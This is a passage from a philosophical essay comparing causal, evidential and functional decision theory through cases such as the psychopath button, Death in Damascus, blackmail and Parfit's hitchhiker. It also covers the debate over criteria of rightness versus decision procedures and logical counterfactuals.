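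Greene thinks it is hard to run an experiment on acts here, because the agent's beliefs about what each act would cause keep changing as she deliberates. He takes this to support Joyce's view that she may choose either city. But it is easy to run an experiment on theories. If the cities are equally pleasant, nearly everyone dies whichever theory they use, so the case doesn't favor any theory. If one city is more pleasant, everyone still dies, but some have a worse last day, so we should want a theory that recommends the more pleasant city. This counts against Joyce's theory, though with the figures above the average loss is only about 50 cents.

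### The psychopath button

In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan (2007), an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but not if she is one herself. She is fairly sure that she isn't, but she also believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it won't make her a psychopath. Wedgwood gives these utilities:

| | She is a psychopath | She is not a psychopath |
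|---|---|---|
| She presses | −90 | 10 |
| She does not press | 0 | 0 |

If p is her probability of being a psychopath, pressing scores −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p. On a simple reading of CDT, she should press if p is below 10%. Wedgwood thinks this is clearly wrong, because once she presses she should be certain that she has killed herself.

Requiring a rational choice to be *ratifiable* would rule out both options. A choice is ratifiable if no alternative looks better on the assumption that she makes it. If she assumes that she will press, not pressing looks better by 90, and if she assumes that she won't, pressing looks better by 10.

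Joyce's method gives a different answer from the simple reading. As the agent becomes inclined to press, she should raise her probability p that she is a psychopath until it reaches 10%, where the two options tie. She then has no reason to prefer pressing, but the method still permits it, so it does not fully match Wedgwood's intuition.

Wedgwood instead changes the formula. He draws on Gandalf's remark in *The Lord of the Rings* that we can't choose the times we live in, only what to do with them. An agent should compare her options within each state of the world, because she can't choose the state. In each state, Wedgwood sets a benchmark halfway between the two options and measures how far each is above or below it. He then averages these differences for each act, weighted by EDT's conditional probabilities. In the table above, pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −5, so she shouldn't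 press. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always $500 above the benchmark and taking one is $500 below it, so she should take both.

This is a repair in the sense above, since it applies to every problem, but one problem causes trouble for it. Suppose a predictor puts $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if it expects the agent to choose left, and $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right if it expects her to choose right. Wedgwood's formula recommends left, because someone who chooses left misses out on only $20, while someone who chooses right misses out on $500. He reports that many philosophers disagree with his intuition here. If the benchmark is the average of *all* her options, including giving her savings to a politician she despises, the terrible options lower it so much that the formula recommends right. Wedgwood suggests ignoring options that she is almost certain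 she will never choose, as well as options that another option dominates.

Ahmed, who opposes CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that if the usual Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's psychopath button doesn't either.

### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Ahmed proposed a version of this story that includes the $1 coin toss Greene discusses. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land, so paying halves her risk.

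If she is undecided between the cities, CDT seems to recommend against paying, because each city scores 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, while the coin scores 500 − 1 = 499. Greene wants a theory that recommends paying, though he is less sure about the act.

Greene also describes a reply that uses Joyce's account. As with the two vials, CDT recommends paying for the coin if the alternative is a tie-break that Death can predict.

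A blog post by Schwarz, *Dicing with death*, asks what exactly Death can predict. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. Schwarz gets these average payoffs when a CDT agent stays undecided until something breaks the tie:

| What Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks a tie | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How she breaks a tie only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
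| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT agents do better in two of the four versions, and only one version looks like a counterexample to CDT. In that version, Schwarz argues, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided, because the agent can be sure that Death will predict how she breaks the tie. But it doesn't recommend anything else either. If the agent is certain she will use the coin, Death can't know where she will be, and going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better because it saves the fee.

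Schwarz admits that this is a little awkward but also finds it intuitive. Suppose the agent must give up both arms to use the coin. If she is confident that she will use it, going to Aleppo seems better, since it offers a fair chance of surviving with her arms intact. He thinks people may favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that the other two aren't.

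He suggests that decision theory might give no answer here, or that we might add a rule for choosing when no option is stable. One such rule would score each option on the assumption that she has settled on it and pick the best, which is the coin. The rule would apply to every problem of this kind, so it isn't an exception made for one story. But it departs from CDT's original idea because it evaluates a choice partly by what the choice is evidence for.

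### Blackmail and Procreation

Defenders of FDT rely heavily on cases, so critics are entitled to do the same. In Schwarz's blackmail case, an agent can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a secret that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent knows that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. FDT still recommends refusing. Schwarz calls this advice insane, but adds that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

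Commenters on his post offer several replies:

- *The case is impossible or rare.* If the blackmailer were infallible, nobody who would refuse could ever receive the threat. If he is merely reliable, few of them do, so FDT agents are still better off on average, which Schwarz grants without accepting it as the test of a theory.
- *FDT might recommend paying.* If the secret is worth $100,000 to her, FDT recommends paying whenever the blackmailer threatens more than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that he can make the blackmailer more reliable than that.
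- *She may not be real.* The person reading the threat could be a hypothetical version of the agent whom the blackmailer is considering, and if she refuses, she probably is. Schwarz says that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

The second reply makes the case less persuasive as an appeal to intuition, because real blackmailers probably make more mistakes than that. It doesn't stop the case from being used as a refutation, since that requires only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough.

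Another commenter gives a version of the hitchhiker problem without a rescue, which Schwarz tidies up. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She can't make him pay, but she convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend, and that she would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9 even though the $20 is already in his wallet, because returning it leaves him with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10. Yudkowsky and Soares suspected that the vividness of the desert affects people's judgement about the hitchhiker. Fred's problem has the same structure, but far fewer people would feel that he ought to pay.

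In Procreation, the agent's father also followed FDT. The case depends on an FDT agent considering what would happen if FDT *in general* gave a different answer, not only what would follow from her own disposition. Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100 to her, a miserable one with them 90, and never existing 0. Let q be the chance that she would not exist if FDT recommended against having children. FDT recommends having them if 90 > 100 × (1 − q), or q > 10%. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and gets 100.

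One defender objects that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on the answer she gives. The comparison would be more equal if each agent had a father who shared her theory, but then most CDT agents would never be born. Another defender says that the story is incoherent. The agent has a reason to have children only because her existence depends on her father's choice, and his existence didn't depend on his own choice. If he had the same reason, it came from his own father, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz replies that the agent only needs *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle the story without paradox.

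Procreation counts against the claim that FDT agents do at least as well as others in every fair problem only if it is itself a fair problem. It also raises a question that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have not worked out. Schwarz asks what we should hold fixed when we suppose that FDT gave a different answer to one problem. If FDT's answers to other problems change too, an agent might have to choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

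### Are the cases too remote to matter?

Lu (2018) observes in *On Dicing with Death* that many supposed counterexamples to CDT feature an adversary with fantastic predictive powers. One might conclude that we can learn nothing from them about decisions people actually make.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about ordinary choices can't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT because the two theories normally agree. The act that brings good news usually also has good effects. Someone who refuses to consider unusual cases must therefore choose between the theories on other grounds. Horwich does so and rejects CDT, partly because it is more complex and partly because it implies that in some situations every possible act is irrational.

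A better reason to take strange cases seriously is that a limiting case can isolate a feature of common ones. People often predict one another, but they also have reputations, feelings and future dealings to consider, so it is hard to tell which of these makes a choice seem right. A case with a perfect predictor and a choice that nobody will ever hear about removes the other factors. Prediction often still matters when it is much less accurate. In "Dicing with Death", if Death is right 60% of the time, an agent who picks a city herself survives 40% of the time. That is worth $400 to her, compared with $499 for using the coin. The coin is better on average as long as Death is right more than 50.1% of the time, and a good poker player might be able to predict people that accurately.

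Schwarz accepts that situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma arise often but denies that those resembling Newcomb's problem do. A problem in his comment section involves three pilots who vote on whether to fly on or land early, with the plane following the majority. They have the same information and reason alike, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has affected one of them, in which case they should land. A pilot's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that a ray has affected one of them. CDT therefore seems to recommend voting to land, and if all three follow it, the plane never reaches its destination. EDT recommends voting to fly on. Schwarz found this perplexing at first glance and noted that such a problem would be relatively easy to set up.

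In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) look for realistic cases in physics. They discuss experiments in which measurements on separated particles give correlated results that are hard to explain. They consider eight hypotheses about these experiments and argue that three of them allow realistic decision problems where CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics.

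A commenter who defends FDT compares thought experiments to the unit tests programmers use to check software. A test may be contrived, but a program that passes every test should also work in ordinary use. Schwarz replies that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails every test in his post. The comparison explains why an unlikely case can be useful, but it assumes we already know the right answers.

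### Support without cases

Schwarz points out that CDT and EDT rest on general arguments as well as cases. The most famous of these arguments are *representation theorems*, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. One such condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that Joyce's theorem for CDT could easily be adapted to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it. The theorem assumes that when an agent supposes she performs an act, her probabilities stay coherent and she regards the act as performed. An FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, which may make her probabilities incoherent. And if she supposes that her function returns "refuse" in the blackmail case, she should conclude that she probably never received a threat and so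 didn't refuse anything. Wedgwood doesn't have such a theorem for his theory either, and he lists finding a substitute among the most important work still to do.

We can't choose between CDT and EDT by theorem alone, because each theory has one. We would still need a reason to accept one theorem's conditions over the other's.

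## A standard of rational choice or a method of choosing

Comparing CDT, EDT and FDT, whether by cases, averages or theorems, makes sense only if the three theories answer the same question. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses distinctions from moral philosophy to explain why he doubts that they do.

### Winning at chess

The winner of a chess game is whoever checkmates the other player's king. A beginner who thought only about this standard would play badly. She would do better with rules of thumb, such as valuing rooks above bishops and keeping her queen back early on. But these rules don't define winning, since a player who brings her queen out on the second move and gives checkmate on the fourth has still won.

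A *criterion of rightness* is like the definition of checkmate, and a decision procedure is like the rules of thumb for playing chess. According to act utilitarianism, the right acts are those that maximize total wellbeing. MacAskill thinks that someone who accepts this criterion should mostly decide by simpler rules, such as almost never lying and being kind to friends and family. A person could meet the criterion every time without having heard of utilitarianism, and someone who learns that utilitarianism is true might then meet it less often, perhaps because people begin to feel that she is using them.

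MacAskill also distinguishes theories by their "evaluative focal points", the things they evaluate, such as acts, motives, characters, dispositions and sets of rules. A theory is *direct* about sets of rules, for example, if it judges them by their own consequences. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism does this, then judges acts by whether they conform to the best set of rules. It is therefore *indirect* about acts, and an act can be right under it even when another would have had better consequences.

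### Whether judging procedures changes the subject

MacAskill could not tell whether FDT is supposed to assess acts, agents, procedures or the outputs of procedures. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares most often ask which procedure would get an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then judge her acts by whether they conform to it. On that reading, FDT resembles rule-consequentialism, while CDT and EDT judge acts directly. He concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and finds it odd that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the three as rivals.

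MacAskill adds that if they are looking for the best procedure, it is unlikely to be FDT, because no human brain could constantly do the calculations that any of the three theories requires. He says he follows none of them and is glad of it.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has a useful notation for this objection:

- **R_CDT** is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
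- **P_CDT** is the procedure of always doing what R_CDT counts as rational.

Garfinkel thinks that philosophers who defend "CDT" usually mean R_CDT, while its critics on LessWrong usually mean P_CDT. Someone can accept R_CDT and still advise against P_CDT. She might say that the hitchhiker should become a person who pays, because this would have the best effects, but that paying at the cash machine is irrational.

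The objection works against anyone who argues that CDT is false simply because agents who use it do badly, but not against Greene, who holds that the rational act *is* the one recommended by the most successful theory. Greene's claim is about acts, so it competes with R_CDT. Garfinkel states a similar criterion, R_UDT, under which an act is rational only if it would be chosen by the procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it all her life. He says it would matter a great deal to academic decision theory if R_UDT were true.

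Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replies that the two also care mainly about the criterion. They called their theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it concerns which choices an agent makes, not the steps she takes to reach them. He also denies that the rest of the field ignores procedures and performance. Joyce answered Death in Damascus with a step-by-step method of deliberation, and philosophers often object to EDT because its followers seem to do badly in the smoking lesion problem.

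Demski concedes that FDT was vague, partly by design, because it was meant to cover a family of theories. He thinks updateless decision theory makes the standard clear and is optimal in a straightforward sense when a single agent makes a series of choices with incomplete information. This answers MacAskill's complaint that the standard is unclear, but not his doubt that it is a good way to judge decision theories.

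### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit argued that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he returns to a case based on an idea of Schelling's, in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. The robber can now see that threats are pointless. He also has less reason to kill anyone, since the man is in no state to call the police.

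Until the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational to act as he did under its influence.

Gauthier objected that these acts benefited the man by convincing the robber that threats would not work on him. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts then have only bad effects. They still result from an advantageous disposition, which is enough to make them rational on the view that Parfit attributes to Gauthier, but Parfit finds that hard to believe.

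FDT does not have to call these acts rational. In the revised story, the robber responds to the drug and would leave even if the man sat quietly, whereas the driver in the desert responds to what the hitchhiker would do at the cash machine. So Parfit's case refutes the principle that it is rational to act on any disposition it is good to have, but it doesn't show that paying the driver is irrational.

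Chappell, who told the story of Joe and the bomb, draws a related distinction in *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). A disposition is "desirable" if having it is best overall, counting how other people react to it. It is "rationality-enhancing" if it is valuable because of the acts it leads to. The drugged man's disposition is desirable, but it leads to worse acts. A causal theorist will say the same about the hitchhiker's willingness to pay, since its whole benefit comes from the driver's reaction.

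### The missing premise

Suppose everyone agrees that agents who use P_CDT do worse than some others. Garfinkel points out that an argument from this to the falsity of R_CDT needs more steps:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use P_CDT get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whatever procedure will get them the most expected lifetime utility.
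3. So agents should not use P_CDT.
4. The true criterion of rightness is not *self-effacing*. That is, it does not tell people to stop using it as their decision procedure.
5. So R_CDT is false.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Garfinkel has the impression that moral philosophers regard self-effacement as only a weak objection to a theory. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing, since calculating the consequences of every act takes a lot of time and effort, and other people dislike being the subject of such calculations. Few philosophers think that this proves utilitarianism false.

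Parfit gives a further reason to doubt step 4. He considers the Self-interest Theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Acquiring a useful disposition is itself an act, and often the best one available. If a person acquires the disposition, she will later do some things that are worse for her than the alternatives, but if she doesn't, she has already failed to do what was best. She therefore can't always act rationally by the theory's standard and has to do the best she can, which usually means acquiring the disposition. Gauthier's theory has the same practical implication and differs only on whether her later acts are rational.

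Gauthier had gone further and used the Self-interest Theory to argue for his own. He reasoned that it would be better for us to believe his theory, so according to the Self-interest Theory we should believe it, and he concluded that it was true. Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. Similarly, CDT's advice to adopt some other procedure can't show that a rival theory is true. That advice might still be a sign that something is wrong with CDT, which is all step 4 requires.

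Garfinkel himself rejects step 4 because it conflicts with Don't Make Things Worse, a principle he finds more convincing and which is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. Under a criterion that respects this principle, the hitchhiker should keep her money, although beforehand she should become someone who pays. Garfinkel therefore concludes that no criterion can satisfy both requirements.

Garfinkel compares them using a variant of Bomb. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if it expects the agent to open the box, and a bomb if it doesn't. It makes one mistake in a trillion predictions. An agent who would never open a box with a bomb in it could take a pill that turns her into someone who would. Garfinkel thinks taking the pill might well be rational. But he thinks it would be deeply irrational for her to then see a bomb, open the box and blow herself up. He doesn't find it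 strange that someone could rationally commit herself to a future irrational act.

A commenter replied that the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse may be less precise than this. It sounds just as obvious that a rational *person* wouldn't do what definitely makes things worse, or that doing so is bad *policy*. Yet CDT recommends becoming a person who does this and adopting a policy of doing it. If the versions about acts, people and policies all seem obvious until we think about Newcomb's problem, the intuition doesn't fully support CDT, which partly violates it. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition is about acts. I doubt either of them could settle this by argument, since they are reporting what seems obvious to them.

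### Rules that recommend themselves

Meacham gives self-effacement more weight than Garfinkel does. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he asks when a decision rule recommends itself. Given a set of credences and utilities, we can use a rule to score every comprehensive strategy. Meacham calls the rule *self-recommending* relative to those credences and utilities if the strategies its followers would carry out are among the highest-scoring.

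Some failures are not the rule's fault. Suppose an agent knows that a coin has landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT may score always betting on heads above an EDT agent's strategy, but only because her future beliefs will be worse than her present ones. Similarly, someone who now cares about happiness may expect to care only about money in ten years. She has reason to prefer a strategy that keeps promoting happiness, because otherwise her later self will pursue the wrong goal by her present standards. A third exception arises when an agent expects to break the rule, like the alcoholic who plans to visit a bar and not drink.

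Meacham sets these cases aside by considering only agents who expect to learn properly from evidence, keep the same utilities and follow the rule. EDT still fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem, where always taking one box is far better, by EDT's own measure, than the strategy its followers use. CDT fails in Satan's apple, where taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping is worth almost 1 by CDT's own measure, while a CDT agent ends up with −9.

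These failures are harder to excuse than the others, because nothing is wrong with the agent's information or goals, and following the rule leads her to a result that is bad by the rule's own standard. Meacham considers them a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule. He allows that CDT or EDT may still be the most plausible theory overall.

A bad rule can also pass the test. Suppose a rule scores strategies by how often they choose the act that comes first alphabetically. Its followers always choose that act, so their strategy gets the highest possible score and the rule recommends itself. Self-recommendation may therefore be desirable in a theory, but it can't make a theory true.

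### Rule worship

Rule-consequentialists face an old complaint, which J. J. C. Smart called rule worship. They favour rules because following them has good consequences, yet they tell an agent to keep a rule even when she can see that breaking it would have better consequences. If the consequences were the reason for having the rule, it is hard to see why she should keep it. Critics can make the same complaint about Gauthier and Greene, who value dispositions or theories for their outcomes and then call an act rational when another would have a better outcome.

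Parfit's version of Joe's story shows the problem. A man on a desert island has become a threat-ignorer, like Joe, and this once saved his life. Now his companion threatens to blow them both up unless the man gives him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands it over. On Gauthier's later view, he should refuse and die, because his disposition has done him more good than harm. Parfit can see why someone who has gained from being trustworthy might feel bound to keep a promise, but he sees no sense in dying out of loyalty to a habit of ignoring threats.

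Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only as long as having it makes one's life go better. It may then be rational for the threat-ignorer to hand over the coconut. But the same change undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps a person when she makes an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, she may do better by losing the disposition just long enough to break her word.

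The complaint is weaker where an agent can't reliably recognize the exceptions. Chappell had suggested that if a disposition is valuable because of the acts it leads to, those acts are always rational, but withdrew this in *Callous vs Caring Consequentialists* (2009). The disposition's value makes the act rational only when the disposition works as a reliable rule of thumb. For example, we should follow the rule against killing people even when murder seems likely to do some good, because such appearances are usually misleading. Other dispositions lead to good acts for different reasons. Someone might treat people better overall if she lets herself lose her temper on Mondays, but that doesn't make the Monday outbursts rational.

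The hitchhiker's rule is not a rule of thumb, because at the cash machine she knows exactly what she would gain by breaking it. FDT's defenders must instead argue that the driver would have foreseen any exception. This explains why she had no better policy, but a critic will reply that she is now choosing an act rather than a policy.

Bensinger makes the same accusation against CDT's defenders, who he thinks are attached to a ritual for making decisions. He thinks anyone who cares about anything in life more than that ritual should prefer FDT, because it gets her more of what she wants. Each side accuses the other of caring about something besides payoffs, and each accusation is correct under the accuser's own way of counting payoffs.

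### The successor that CDT would choose

Bensinger and others use the name "son-of-CDT" for the decision procedure that CDT would recommend its followers adopt in its place. They don't think it is FDT, because a CDT agent who changes her decision procedure considers only what the change will cause.

Suppose such an agent can rewrite herself at noon on Monday. On Friday she will play two games of Newcomb's problem. The predictor in the first game modelled her reasoning on Sunday, and the predictor in the second will do so on Tuesday. Each is right 99% of the time, even about people who rewrite themselves.

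On Monday, she can't change what the first predictor has done. If q is her probability that the first opaque box is full, a rule of taking one box there is worth $1,000,000q, and a rule of taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. But her rewriting will affect what the second predictor finds. In that game, a rule of taking one box is worth $990,000 and a rule of taking both is worth $11,000. She therefore rewrites herself to take both boxes in the first game and one box in the second. These are the average winnings of agents who decide in different ways:

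| | Predicted on Sunday | Predicted on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT throughout | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT until Monday, then its successor | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT throughout | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

If she had rewritten herself on Saturday, she would have chosen to take one box in both games. Bensinger sees no principled reason for her choice to depend on the date. He thinks the cut-off is left over from a faulty starting point, and that someone willing to go this far should adopt updateless decision theory. He also argues that the successor has lost CDT's main attraction. If the boxes in the second game are transparent, it takes the million and leaves behind $1,000 that it can see, which violates Don't Make Things Worse.

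Garfinkel answers that Don't Make Things Worse is a principle about acts. It implies that some of the successor's choices are irrational, but not that adopting the successor was irrational. He also questions the claim that the successor gets less utility than FDT. By CDT's measure, the successor is the best procedure the agent could adopt on Monday. In the example, she expects $1,000,000q + $991,000 from the successor and $1,000,000q + $990,000 from switching to FDT. The successor's average in the table, however, is $979,000 lower than FDT's. Bensinger prefers the averages, because each theory has its own account of what "expected" utility means.

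They also disagree about what the successor would do. Bensinger imagines ten people deciding whether to vote or stay home and watch a film. Voting is worth the trouble only if all ten do it, and they reason in similar ways. He thinks someone who adopted the successor at twenty would cooperate if the similarity came from a summer they spent together after that birthday, but not if it came from a shared childhood. Garfinkel doubts that she would take such correlations into account at all. A person with a twin can't make the twin cooperate by changing herself, so CDT gives her no reason to become someone who cooperates. Bensinger grants this if the twin is a copy made in the past. But if someone will copy her tomorrow, changing herself today will also change the copy.

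I think Bensinger's cut-off therefore needs a correction. A CDT agent cares whether rewriting herself *affects* the other party, and a correlation can arise after the switch without any such effect. If she and the other voters all learn from the same teacher next year, they may come to think alike, but her rewriting won't have made any of them vote, so her successor should ignore that correlation. The successor should take account of Tuesday's prediction, because the predictor will be examining the agent she has become.

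Greene's argument has a similar cut-off, the time when the agent can adopt a theory. For predictions made before then, success-first decision theory is therefore closer to CDT's successor than to FDT.

### What both sides would build

The two sides agree about many practical questions. Under both R_CDT and R_UDT, it is rational to commit to one-boxing before anyone has made a prediction, even if the boxes will be transparent. The two sides disagree about whether it is rational to keep the commitment once the agent is in the room.

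Garfinkel thinks the criteria also agree about much of what we should build into AI systems. Suppose a designer is making two copies of a program that will play one round of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma against each other, and she wants both to do well. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Since her choice determines what both programs do, by R_CDT she should make them cooperate. But a program that is already running and can change only itself gets more points by defecting, whatever its copy does, so by R_CDT it should not turn itself into a cooperator.

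The two sides will also disagree about cases where the prediction was made before the designer started work. Meacham notes that even a CDT agent who can bind herself takes both boxes if the predictor made its prediction before she was born. During the discussion, Garfinkel became less sure that the criteria would always agree about design. MacAskill expects the best program for an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on what the world is like and how much computing power the program has.

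One participant asked Garfinkel what was left to argue about. If CDT never makes things worse and updateless decision theory is the better general policy, perhaps no criterion is uniquely correct. The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly proved that no voting system can satisfy every condition that seems reasonable. Garfinkel accepts that there may be no correct criterion, but he thinks that when two requirements conflict, we can often keep the idea they describe and give up one of them. For example, someone who decides that the existence of evil is incompatible with an all-powerful and all-good God might still believe in a God who is not all-good.

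### Judging everything by its effects

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT without judging acts indirectly. He credits the LessWrong community with asking what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists tend to neglect. He proposes a *global* theory, on which the right act, disposition, rule or anything else is the one that maximizes expected utility. He prefers global CDT, the version that measures expected utility causally.

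In a prisoner's dilemma, global CDT implies that defecting is the right act, provided the other player would use her money badly. It can also imply that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can recognize cooperators or because cooperators get more chances to cooperate. MacAskill says much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, when on his view the disposition is rational and the act is irrational.

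An obvious objection is that nobody can follow both the advice to be disposed to pay the driver and the advice to keep the money. A person who is truly disposed to pay will pay, so it seems pointless to give her both. Some people argue from this that if she has the disposition, it can't be true that she ought to keep the money, since "ought" implies "can". But by the same argument, someone disposed to keep the money would have no obligation to pay, and anyone would be excused for whatever they were firmly disposed to do. Parfit answers a similar argument by saying that a person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, when nothing but her own desires or dispositions stopped her.

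Global CDT therefore seems consistent, and it accounts for most of the intuitions on both sides. But it doesn't support every verdict that FDT's defenders want. If a predictor examined someone's parents before she was born and filled the boxes accordingly, her disposition had no effect on what is in them, so the right disposition for her is presumably to take both. And once the hitchhiker is at the cash machine, global CDT implies that she should keep the $1,000, although it also implies that she should be the kind of person who will hand it over.

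## The objection that the field seeks theories instead of answers

Someone facing Newcomb's problem wants to know whether to take one box or both. Greene, Yudkowsky and Soares would all tell her to take one, on the grounds that the best decision theory recommends it. But nobody has finished working out what the best decision theory is, so she could fairly object that they have given her a research programme instead of an answer.

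A critic can also object that we seem to need to know which choices are good before we can judge a procedure. But if we knew that, we could have told her what to do without mentioning procedures. The critic can add that the search may never end if no procedure does best in every problem, as Fallenstein's "evil" problems suggest.

Defenders of CDT and EDT are also looking for theories, but theirs are finished enough to apply to most problems. FDT is the critic's best evidence, because it has no account of the one step that distinguishes it from CDT.

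### Supposing that a function had a different output

Suppose an agent's decision function returns "both boxes". Under FDT, she has to consider what would be true if it returned "one box". What a function returns is a mathematical fact, so she is considering what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*, while writers on LessWrong usually call it a "logical counterfactual". *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes the task as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which others.

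Ordinary counterfactuals are easier. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains how to calculate them, using the smoking lesion problem as an example. We write an equation for each variable. The equation for whether a person smokes includes whether she has the lesion, among other variables. To suppose that she smokes, we delete the equation for smoking and replace that variable with "smokes" in the other equations. This doesn't change whether she has the lesion, because smoking doesn't appear in the equation for the lesion. If she would have smoked anyway, no variable's value changes.

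We can't do this with a mathematical function. Its output follows from its definition and the rules of arithmetic, and if we keep those, they still imply "both boxes". So we have to give up some other mathematical truths as well, and nobody has said which.

Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, however absurd, until they reach a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned like this, they could derive anything. They could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz adds that we understand suppositions best when they are about particular events at particular times. The supposition that FDT gives a certain answer to a certain problem is not about such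 an event, and he says we have no good model for suppositions of that kind, even when they are possible.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. An agent who compared her options this way would find every option worthless except the one she actually takes. He concludes that without an account of how to make such suppositions, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new theory. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was milder in an interview. She thought nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory as rigorously as CDT and EDT, and she wasn't sure whether they were real competitors or intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

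FDT's defenders acknowledge this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are, though they think we can consider the classic problems without one.

### Whether other theories have the same gap

Demski replies that FDT confronts a difficulty that will arise for other theories too. For example, a program that follows EDT might be able to prove theorems about its own code. If it proves that it will take both boxes, the probability that it takes one is zero, and the formula for conditional probability then requires it to divide by zero. Schwarz points out that many philosophers think such conditional probabilities make sense anyway, but the program would still need a way to calculate them.

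CDT requires a diagram of what causes what, and its defenders usually take the diagram as given. One commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* thinks CDT has a similar problem at its foundations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains causation in terms of interventions, and it is hard to define an intervention without already using the idea of a cause.

Demski at first went further and argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing a physical event had gone differently also means supposing that some mathematical truth is false. He withdrew the argument after another commenter answered that we can describe a physical system with equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Schwarz also denies that CDT agents have to imagine anything impossible, because a CDT agent who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function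 returns "one box" and that she acts on it, and such an agent could exist.

The comparison with CDT only partly succeeds. CDT and FDT both rely on facts about dependence that they don't explain, but scientists can find causes by experiment, for example by giving a drug to some patients and not others. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that we have no similar method for finding out what depends on a mathematical function.

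Demski doubts the contrast is so sharp. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than to learn that the two are running on different computers. But it would have learned this from a correlation, and FDT is supposed to ignore some correlations. Demski himself says a robot that got the right answer this way would have done so by accident.

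### Attempts to fill the gap

Soares and Fallenstein discussed two early attempts to formalize these suppositions. One used diagrams, and the other searched for proofs, as Fallenstein's updateless agent does. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek argues that most people don't need such a theory to use FDT.

His argument depends on an ambiguity. There are eight planets. If someone says "suppose the number of planets were odd", we imagine a solar system with seven or nine planets. If they say "suppose eight were odd", we have to imagine something impossible. The supposition "my decision function returns 'one box'" has the same two readings. It can mean that the function the agent actually uses has a different output, which is impossible, or that she uses a different function, which is possible. Schwarz had suggested something similar, that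 the agent should suppose she is the kind of person who takes one box.

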